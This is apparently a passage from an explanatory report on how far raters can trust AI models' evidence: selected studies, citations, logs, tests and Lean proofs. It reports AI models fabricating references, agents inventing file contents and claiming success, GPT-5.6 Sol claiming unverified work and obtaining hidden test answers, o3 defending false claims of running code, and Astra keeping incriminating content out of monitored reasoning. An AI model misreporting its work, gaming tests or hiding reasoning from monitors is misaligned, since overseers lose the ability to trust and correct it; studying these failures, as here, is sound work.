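| Model's choice from ten | 62% |
| Model's choice from twenty | 51% |
| All ten shown, and only these three favourable | 3% |

Each of the three studies is hard evidence of its own result, but none proves anything about the seven that the model left out. If the model had room to show four favourable studies out of the ten, the chance that the treatment works would be 74 per cent and the rater could approve, because a treatment that doesn't work would often fail to produce four.

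Milgrom analysed this kind of selection in a version of his model where the buyer can take in only some of the seller's data. In equilibrium the seller shows his best items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen. If a product has ten test scores and the seller shows her 9, 8 and 8, she concludes that the other seven are at most 8. Her inference is correct, but how much she learns depends on how finely the results are graded. If studies are graded only as favourable or unfavourable and she sees only favourable ones, the hidden ones could still be either.

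The calculation also requires her to know that there were ten studies. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) examines what happens when the receiver does not know how much evidence exists. New hedge funds often trade with their own money before they accept outside investors, who cannot see when this trial period began. A manager can therefore drop the early weeks and show only the later ones. If the weekly returns were low, low, low, high, high, low, high, high, the last five weeks contain four high returns and one low one, while the full record is evenly split. However long a record the manager shows, he may have cut an earlier part, so investors always have some reason to be suspicious.

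In Jiang's equilibrium, some managers also include bad early weeks that they could have dropped. If every fund with a poor record showed nothing, an empty record would look so bad that funds with only slightly poor records would do better to show them. But investors treat a record that includes these extra bad weeks the same as the most flattering part of it. Likewise, an admitted weakness in a justification doesn't prove that the model has shown everything.

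The freedom to select evidence can also change what a sender does before it has any evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a manager who cares only about the short-term share price and must choose between two projects. The safe project makes the company worth 4 for certain, while the risky one makes it worth 6 or 0 with equal chances, for an average of 3. If investors expect the safe project, they will value the company at 4 when they hear nothing. The manager then does better by secretly choosing the risky project, announcing a 6 and keeping quiet about a 0. Choosing the safe project is therefore not an equilibrium. In their general model, this incentive can reduce the value produced to as little as half of what the best project would have produced. An AI model that earns approval for its most impressive finding is in a similar position. Training could favour trying many unreliable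 analyses and reporting whichever came out well over doing a single careful analysis.

An opponent can sometimes undo the effects of selection. In an example that Ben-Porath and colleagues adapt from work by Lipman and Duane Seppi, a judge must decide how much damage a defendant caused. The plaintiff's lawyer wants a high figure and the defendant's lawyer a low one. Only the defendant's lawyer has evidence, and she may show only one item, which can only rule out one particular wrong figure. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure first. The judge accepts it unless the defendant's lawyer disproves it, in which case he accepts hers. If the plaintiff's lawyer exaggerated, she would disprove his figure and name a lower one, so he does best to name the true figure, which she cannot disprove. This works because the two lawyers want opposite things, whereas a rater with one justification hears only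 from the side that wants her approval.

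## What quotations and citations prove

The three studies in the example of selected evidence were real, and the model reported them accurately. A rater who reads a citation usually doesn't know whether the study is real or accurately reported. Any model can write an author, a title and a year in the right format, so an unchecked citation is only nominal evidence. It can become hard evidence when somebody checks it, but how much it proves depends on what they checked.

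### Six questions about a citation

The clerk's model cited page 112 of Hartley's book for the claim that courts apply late-payment clauses as written. The clerk can check whether the book exists, whether the model gave its details correctly, whether page 112 discusses this point, and whether it supports the claim. Even if it does, Hartley may be unreliable on the law, or the model may have left out a contrary judgment.

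| Question | What the check takes | Does a database lookup settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A search for the title | Usually, if the database covers the field |
| Are its details right? | Comparing author, year, publisher and identifier with the catalogue record | Yes, apart from page numbers |
| Does it contain the passage? | The full text | Only if the database holds the full text |
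| Does the passage support the claim? | Reading the passage in context and comparing it with the claim | No |
| Is the source reliable? | Knowledge of the field, or other sources on the same point | No |
| Is contrary evidence missing? | An independent search | No |

The checks that a database can do reveal the least about whether an answer is correct. A model that can name one real book can cite it for any claim, right or wrong, so the book's existence is little evidence for the claim. Whether the source supports the claim is the first question on the list that connects the two, and even a supporting passage is weak evidence if the source is unreliable.

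Suppose that a catalogue lists Hartley's book, the record matches the details the model gave, and a text search finds the model's exact phrase on page 112, in this passage invented for the example: "Many suppliers assume that courts apply such clauses as written. In the cases below, judges cut the rate or refused interest altogether." The citation passes the first three checks. It fails the fourth because Hartley mentions the claim only as a common mistake, which the clerk has to read the second sentence to discover.

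A quotation raises the same questions, but a computer can answer more of them. If the clerk has the contract as a file, a program can search it for the words that the model attributed to clause 9. An exact match confirms the wording, provided that the file didn't come from the model, which could have invented the whole contract. A match doesn't show whether the clause applies, because the words could appear under the heading "Terms of the previous agreement", or clause 14 could exempt the first month.

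### References written from memory

A model without a search tool has to reconstruct a reference from what it learned in training. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it. A program then searched four bibliographic indexes for each title the models gave, and the researchers reviewed the near matches by hand.

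Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent gave a title that matched no paper. Another 12.0 per cent gave a real title but no identifier that led to the paper, and 30.9 per cent gave both a real title and a working identifier. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7 per cent. These figures include some old and very small models, the worst of which fabricated 98.4 per cent of its references. The fabrication rate among the five models released in 2026 was 35.3 per cent.

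Many references to real papers also had wrong details. When a model gave a real title and a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the list of authors was right only 51.7 per cent of the time. Typically the model named the first author correctly and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often, in 77.6 and 76.6 per cent of responses, but Opus named their authors correctly in 78.7 per cent of cases and Sonnet in 28.7 per cent. A search by title alone would have missed this difference. An identifier can also belong to a different paper, as when one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

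Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 per cent of all requests, but it declined 52.1 per cent of them. Of the references it supplied, 21.3 per cent were fabricated. Declining may often have been the right response, because 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, and some may have had no real paper to fit them. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers supported the passages, so a reference with every detail correct had passed only the first two checks.

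Measured fabrication rates depend heavily on how strictly a study matches references to real papers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and scored each from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled a record in one of three databases. With a matching threshold of 80, the share of unmatched references ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a threshold of 65, it ranged from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent.

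The lower figures are probably closer to the rate at which these models invent papers. A language model with web search examined 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 to be real. Many references that the strict rule counts as fabricated are therefore real papers with garbled details. Only 6.0 per cent of the unmatched references resembled no indexed publication.

Naser also asked each model the same thing three times. Of the references that a model gave only once, 28.6 per cent matched a real paper, compared with 88.9 per cent of those it gave at least twice. A rater without a database could therefore repeat the question to get some evidence about whether a source exists, but only about that. When the prompts did not request references, none of the 3,030 responses contained one.

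Demanding a particular kind of reference can make fabrication worse. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for references on 144 questions under five sets of instructions. The share of references their program could confirm existed did not exceed 47.5 per cent for any model under any instructions. When the instructions required recent publication dates, that share fell from 38.1 to 11.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5 to 1.9 per cent for GPT-4o. Yet no model dated more than 2.6 per cent of its references outside the required range, so a rater who checked only the dates would have found little wrong.

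The program could neither confirm nor reject 36 to 61 per cent of the references, depending on the model and the instructions. When the researchers checked 35 of these unconfirmed references by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, and could not decide about the other 15. A failed lookup is a reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than a successful lookup.

### References found by search

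A model with a search tool can copy the address of a page it has found, which makes invented sources less common but does not eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests web links supplied by ten models, most of which had search. Between 5 and 18 per cent of each model's links failed to open. The researchers looked for these links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, to separate pages that had disappeared from pages that had never existed. Between 3 and 13 per cent of each model's links both failed to open and had no archived copy.

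When a rater finds a dead link, the page may once have existed. OpenAI's deep research agent runs many searches to write a long report. 10.1 per cent of its links failed, but about two-thirds of those were to pages that had once existed. The archive does not hold every page, so a missing copy does not prove that the link was invented.

Newer models produce working links more reliably, but the linked pages often do not support what the model wrote. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with search tools, drawing on 130 research questions. A program opened every link, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were on topic. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged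 from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

With GPT-5.4, only one link in 2,159 failed, but the cited pages supported only 47.7 per cent of its claims. A rater who only checked whether the links opened would have learned practically nothing about whether the pages supported the claims, because the links opened equally often for supported and unsupported claims.

Letting models search more made their citations less likely to support their claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that a model with more material to combine is more likely to cite the wrong page for a fact.

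*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors through systems in which several agents shorten text as they pass it to one another. Agents that summarised a single document made few mistakes, but most of the others made many. In the two systems built on stronger models, the most common failure was a citation error by the agent that coordinated the others.

The percentages from Onweller and colleagues may be too pessimistic. Their program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without one, including any that the citation was not meant to cover. The judge also counted claims as unsupported when it was uncertain. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it.

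A yes-or-no judgment also hides partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers in three models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. According to one language model acting as judge, 37.4 per cent of the papers supported the claim, 46.7 per cent supported it in part and 15.9 per cent were the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6 per cent. By the first judge's figures, the success rate is 37 per cent if partial support doesn't count and 84 per cent if it does. A rater must also decide whether to count partial support when a claim about everyone cites a study of adults in one country.

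*DeepTRACE* (2025) uses two measures to separate bad citations from missing ones. Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation thoroughness is the share of all supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites. For example, if four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and there are ten supporting links in total, its accuracy is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10. An answer could score perfectly on both measures and still omit every source that contradicts it.

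### GopherCite and quotations that cannot be invented

Some of these checks can be built into the system that writes the answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was done in GopherCite, DeepMind's question-answering system. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search, and a language model read the resulting pages. The model then wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. As it wrote the quotation, the software blocked any word that did not match the page. Without this restriction, the largest model quoted perfectly only about 75 per cent of the time after its initial training.

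GopherCite therefore guaranteed that the page existed and that the quotation was accurate. Human raters judged whether the quotation supported the claim, and their judgments trained a reward model. In the final evaluation, raters found the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80 per cent of short factual questions and 67 per cent of questions asking for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the 30 per cent of questions on which its answers had the lowest predicted reward, these figures rose above 90 and 80 per cent respectively.

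An answer can be supported by a quotation and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, raters judged 59.3 per cent of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative. The requirement to quote contributed to this gap, because the web pages in the search results did not state that Red Bull cannot make people grow wings, and GopherCite therefore had nothing to quote in support of a true answer. The negative claim was harder to prove than the positive one, as with the missing contract exemption.

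GopherCite also accepted whatever pages the search returned, and it supported each answer with a single quotation that could be one-sided. Training could do little about this because the reward model received only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so a contradiction in the next paragraph would not have changed the reward.

### Debate with verified quotations

Menick and colleagues suggested that an opponent looking for evidence against a claim could expose misleading quotations. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued for opposing answers to a question about a short story, and a judge who could not read the story chose between them. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly and unverified otherwise. Judges were told to trust only verified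 quotations, so under the rules an unverified one was cheap talk.

With a debate, human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the two answers. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases, they were right 78 per cent of the time. Language models acting as judges did worse, at 76 per cent with a debate, 48 per cent with only the question and answers, and 54 per cent with a single advocate.

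The single advocate had the same quotation tool, so verified wording alone did not protect the judges from error. Selecting the single advocate's arguments for persuasiveness made the language-model judges less accurate, but selecting both debaters' arguments this way made them more accurate. In a debate, each side can quote what the other left out. Human judges who heard a single advocate erred most often because they failed to get the crucial quotations from a model defending the wrong answer.

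Another comparison, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, removed either the quotations or the arguments around them. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, so the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer more than they helped the judge. Language-model judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions, so correct labels on evidence are not enough if the receiver ignores them.

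The experiment avoided some difficulties that raters normally face. The story was the final authority on what happened in it, so nobody had to ask whether the source was reliable, and it was short enough for both debaters to read in full. Khan and colleagues left open whether the method would work for a scientific question with a large literature.

Commercial systems have since adopted features similar to GopherCite's. Onweller and colleagues mention a service that Anthropic introduced in 2025, which returns the exact position of the cited text in the source document. This makes it easy to find the passage, but somebody still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

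### A fabricated citation under a true claim

If courts really do apply late-payment clauses as written but Hartley's book does not exist, the claim is true and the citation proves nothing. A rater who discovers the fabrication should lower her confidence in the claim only to the extent that fabricated citations accompany wrong answers more often than right ones.

Suppose half of all answers are right, and fabricated citations appear in 20 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. An answer with a fabricated citation then has a 40 per cent chance of being right (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3)). If fabrication were equally common in both groups, the chance would stay at 50 per cent. Both chances are below the rater's threshold of two-thirds, so she would reject the answer in either case for lack of proof, without having shown that it is wrong.

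There is little direct evidence on how strong the connection is. *OpenBioRQ* detected no association between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. However, that comparison concerns real papers that do not fit the claim, and failing to detect an association does not prove there is none.

The rater could also find another source that supports the claim. She would then be right to approve the claim, but because of evidence she had found herself. If she can give only one mark, approving the answer rewards the invented reference along with the true claim, and training makes both more common. Separate marks would let her approve the claim and penalise the citation.

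### A real source that the model never used

A model may produce an answer from memory and attach a source afterwards. GopherCite always wrote its claim before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation reflected the model's reason for the claim.

*ReportBench* (2025) describes a citation error that probably came from the model's memory. OpenAI's deep research system credited a method to a researcher named Kulkarni and cited a real paper that described the method but had no author of that name. Kulkarni had published on the same subject in work that the system did not cite. The paper speculates that the model confused something from its training with the source it was citing. Rao and colleagues found a different sign of the same problem. For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models had written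 the addresses without retrieving any pages. The researchers could not confirm that this had happened because they lacked access to the systems.

A reader can decide whether the claim is true without knowing whether the model used the source. A genuine deed proves ownership even if the owner found it only after claiming the house. Likewise, if page 112 supports the claim and Hartley is reliable, the clerk has good evidence even if the model never processed that page.

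Whether the model read the source before or after writing its answer matters when the rater draws conclusions about things she has not checked. One accurate citation gives her some reason to trust the uncited sentences around it if the model worked from Hartley's chapter, but not if it added the citation afterwards. A model that settles on an answer and then searches for agreement can find a supporting page for many false claims, so the rater would need to look for contrary sources before relying on that page. A log of the model's searches could show that it opened the page before writing the answer, but not that the page influenced what it wrote.

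## What tests, calculations and formal proofs prove

A real source can support a claim even if the model never read it, but a reported test result is no evidence if nobody ran the test. The clerk's model wrote that it had run its program on 20 test invoices and that all 20 gave the expected figure. It could have written the same sentence after running only two tests, or none.

### Who ran the test

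The clerk could run the tests herself or read a log that the software around the model records automatically and that the model cannot edit. If she does neither, she has to rely on the model's own account.

If a clerk runs the tests on her own computer and sees the program pass, she has hard evidence, because a failing program could not produce that result. The system's log of a test run is nearly as good, because a model that never ran the tests cannot create an entry showing that it did. A result that the model merely reports is nominal evidence, because any model can write "all 20 passed". The clerk has to read the log where the system stores it, because a model can also type the times, file names and ticks of a log pasted into its answer.

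A saved file also doesn't prove that a download succeeded. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers? (2025)* describes some AI agents that invented a file's contents when their download tool was not working, then saved the file and reported success. A user who looked in the folder would have found a file, but the download tool's log would have shown the failure.

An authentic log can show the right number even when the claimed calculation didn't produce it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new family of models, describes an incident inside the company. The model GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified" when it had not. When someone challenged this, the model found that its script assigned the known target value, and that the integral it claimed to have computed had never produced the result. An authentic log of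 that script would have shown the right number. A log proves that a particular program ran and printed a particular output, but somebody has to read the program to know what the output means.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, but it is less reliable than a log because the model writes it. In tests where its tools did not work, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned in its reasoning to disclose the problem and then presented unverified work as finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next flagship model, Astra, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

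### Reports of work that never happened

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to do so. When questioned, it sometimes defended the claim, and in one case it said it had used a laptop outside the chat. Anyone who knew the model had no such tool could reject these claims without seeing a log. Many current systems can run code, so knowing what they can do is not enough to reject a false report from one of them.

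OpenAI now estimates how often its models misreport their work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used another model to label the replies. Sol misrepresented what it had completed about 30 per cent less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, did in the same kind of simulation. The improvement is encouraging but uncertain, because OpenAI compared many behaviours without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the apparent changes may be due to chance.

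Coding agents gave OpenAI more cause for concern. In a simulation of its own staff's coding work, Sol's actions were seriously unwanted more often than GPT-5.5's, though still rarely. In real use, the company saw cases of cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the cause. The two findings are compatible because a long coding job gives a model many more chances to get stuck than a single chat reply does.

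In a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This does not show that false reports of completed work also fell by half, because the GPT-5.6 report describes overclaiming success as usually a low-severity fault, and a count of more serious faults would miss most of it.

### What a passing test proves

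Suppose that the clerk does run the tests. This short program, invented here and written in the language Python, calculates interest at 1.5 per cent a month:

```
def interest(amount, due, paid):
    months = paid.month - due.month
    return amount * 0.015 * months
```

The program's second line calculates how many months late the payment was by subtracting the number of the due month from the number of the month of payment, so March to June is 6 − 3 = 3. The model that wrote the program also wrote three tests, which cover an ordinary late payment, a short delay and an on-time payment, and the clerk adds a fourth.

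| Test | Amount | Due | Paid | Expected | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first | £2,400 | 1 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 | £108 | £108 |
| Model's second | £1,000 | 10 January 2026 | 10 February 2026 | £15 | £15 |
| Model's third | £500 | 5 May 2026 | 5 May 2026 | £0 | £0 |
| Clerk's | £2,400 | 1 November 2025 | 1 February 2026 | £108 | −£324 |

The clerk's test runs from November to the following February. The program subtracts month 11 from month 2, gets minus nine months, and calculates that the supplier owes its late-paying customer £324. The program did pass the first three tests, but those passes proved only that it gives the right figures for those three invoices.

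A model that overlooks the new year when writing a program may well overlook it again when writing the tests, so more tests from the same model may add little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all programs are right and that right programs pass every test. Of the wrong programs, 40 per cent contain an error that the model's tests never expose. Each test catches half of the other wrong programs, independently of the other tests. Then 47.5 per cent of wrong programs pass three tests, and a program that passes all three has a 68 per cent chance of being right. After 20 tests, the chance rises only to 71 per cent, because the tests still can't expose the hidden errors.

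If the clerk instead adds one test of her own to the first three, and it exposes three-quarters of the hidden errors and nothing else, the chance rises to 85 per cent. Here, one test from a different source raises the chance more than 17 extra tests from the model do.

Her fourth test would still not reveal an overlooked exemption such as clause 14, because all four expected figures are based on interest running from the due date. To catch that error, she needs to work out an expected figure from the contract itself, such as £72 for the first invoice.

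### When a model can learn the expected answers

A test is also weaker evidence if the model can find out what is in it. A program that stored the expected figures for the four invoices would pass all four tests without being able to calculate interest.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In some cases, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task.

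METR estimated Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. The model's work was the same in all three calculations, and METR did not consider any of the results a robust measurement.

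METR could reclassify only the cheating it found, so better detection could have moved the first estimate further. METR also believes that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats, so the rate may be different in other uses. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, and that review is unlikely to have produced a finding this unflattering to OpenAI.

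The clerk can make this kind of cheating harder by choosing her tests after she has the program and not showing them to the model.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Hidden tests are fair only if they check what the task asked for. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, has often not met this condition. Each problem comes from a bug reported in real software. The model receives the report and the code and must write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

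OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4 per cent of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one case they required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description. A model could fix the fault correctly and still fail because it had given the function a different name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked work that was not in the description. One description covered a single fault, but the original programmers had repaired three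 together, and the tests checked all three. Another 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

OpenAI selected the 138 audited problems because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

A failed test does not prove that a program is wrong, because the test may be badly written. Suppose that half of all programs are right, and a badly written test fails every wrong program and 60 per cent of the right ones. A program that fails has a 37.5 per cent chance of being right (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5)). If a rater rejects it, her rating also trains the model to meet the test's arbitrary requirements.

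Passes were doubtful as well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. One required a setting that the description did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning contained details from the software's published release notes. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems, which suggests that those problems had been in its training data. The better a model remembers a problem, the weaker a pass is as evidence of how it would do on a new one.

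Careful review reduces such flaws, but it is expensive and does not eliminate them. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. In its February audit, OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

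### Calculations that are easy to check

Some answers need no test because the rater can check them completely. If a model gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8051, the rater can confirm this with one multiplication. If she looked for the factors herself by trying each prime number in turn, she would make 22 unsuccessful divisions before reaching 83.

The factors 83 and 97 prove that 8051 is not prime, however the model found them. It may have tried every prime, remembered the answer, or noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A reader can check the factors by multiplying them, and a false pair would not give 8051. The correct pair is hard evidence even if the model invented everything it says about its method.

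Finding a number's factors takes longer than checking them, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the number. If somebody multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, an ordinary computer can check the factors in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method would let it find them in a human lifetime. Similarly, it may take hours to arrange 40 exams without a clash, but only minutes to confirm that a proposed timetable has none.

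Proving a negative is often harder, as it was with the missing contract exemption. For example, 8053 is prime, and the simplest way to confirm that it has no factors besides 1 and itself is to divide it by all 24 primes up to 89. Many everyday calculations also have no quick check. To check the total of 10,000 payments, the rater generally has to add them up again, though a computer can do this for her.

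Even a perfect check of a calculation does not show that the inputs are right, such as the number of months used to get the clerk's £108. Nor does it show that the formula is right. If the contract compounded interest each month, the correct calculation would be 2,400 × (1.015³ − 1), or £109.63. Neither that calculation nor the model's contains an arithmetical error, and only the contract can show which one applies.

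### What a proof checker guarantees

A mathematical proof in ordinary prose is much harder to check than a multiplication. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. With a formal proof, a computer does most of the checking.

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements together with their proofs. A small core program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. This check is routine, even if the proof took years to find, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they sound. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the assumptions, unless the kernel has a fault.

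The rater has to check that the proof is complete. Lean lets an author fill a gap with the word "sorry" and warns that a step is missing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing problems in August 2026, each with a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained no "sorry". An author can also complete a proof by adding an assumption of his own, but the proof may then be worthless. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, so this takes little time to check.

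It takes more judgment to decide whether the formal statement means what the prose claims. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are endlessly many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Here are two attempts to state it, where N and p are whole numbers starting from zero:

1. For every N there is a p such that p is greater than N, and p and p + 2 are both prime.
2. For every N there is a p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

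The first statement is the conjecture. The second is trivially true because one can always choose p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, so the condition after "if" is false and the statement holds. Lean would accept a correct proof of the second statement, and a careless reader might believe it proved the conjecture.

A Lean proof is hard evidence for its formal statement, but that statement may not match the prose claim. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* says experts still need to validate the translation of the August results into code. The same model found the arguments and wrote the Lean versions, according to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, so a misreading of a problem could appear in both. Comparing the formal statement with the prose claim is usually far less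 work than reading the whole proof, although the definitions in the formal statement can be long and technical.

Formal proofs can also cover programs. A proof that the clerk's program counts months correctly for every pair of dates would rule out the new-year error and every other counting error her tests might miss. But someone would still have to define "correctly", and if the definition left out clause 14, the program would meet it and still charge £108.

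### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the proofs came with formal versions in Lean, but others did not, and OpenAI warned that some results without one could contain issues.

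Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Lean is good at catching sign errors, since a step with the wrong sign does not normally follow from the one before it. Lean cannot show that a result is new or important.

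Readers depend on experts to check the remaining results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results typically need months or years of review, and that the group of mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI will add more Lean versions as they become available, so some of these results may be checked sooner.

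The number of problems attempted matters much more for the prose proofs than for the formal ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and that 2 per cent of its 3,700 failures look convincing enough to publish. The published set would contain 300 correct proofs and 74 wrong ones, so about one in five would be wrong. Checking every proof in Lean would remove the 74, provided the formal statements were right, and the number of failed attempts does not affect whether a proof is valid.

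A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true, but it can't confirm what OpenAI says about how the model found it. The company said that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and it told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the single-agent claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

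## Whether people check the evidence they are shown

A log, a proof or a page of a book can expose a wrong answer only if the rater looks at it. If she approves answers just because they have links underneath, a model can get a wrong answer approved by adding links. Most research on this question uses citations, because experimenters can add, remove or swap them without changing the answer.

### Votes for answers with citations

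The largest dataset comes from Search Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and vote for the one they prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report 12,652 votes collected over seven weeks in spring 2025. They used the formula that reward models commonly use to estimate how much each feature of an answer adds to its score. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, so answers with more citations tended to win.

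The researchers then asked whether citations had to support the claims beside them to win votes. For about 800 conversations, a language model classified each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. On the paper's normalised scale, an answer one unit ahead in supporting citations would win 57.1 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal rival, compared with 56.8 per cent for an answer one unit ahead in irrelevant citations.

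Contradicting citations had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that voters overlooked them, because 800 conversations may contain few such citations. Irrelevant citations were often hard to spot without opening the link and reading carefully, because some pages were loosely related to the claim and some claims said slightly more than the page supported.

Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational", so we cannot tell from the votes whether a useless citation would win support for an answer that was otherwise the same. Answers with many citations also differ from others in ways that voters might like. They may be longer, and length had a coefficient of 0.334. They may also draw on a better search. One model, sonar-pro, won 63.9 per cent of the time with more room for search results and 57.6 per cent with less. Users were not voting carelessly, since experts who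 reviewed 100 of the comparisons agreed with them 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

### Citations that lead to random pages

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. In March 2024 they had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web page's address. Some participants got pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got pages picked at random from other people's questions.

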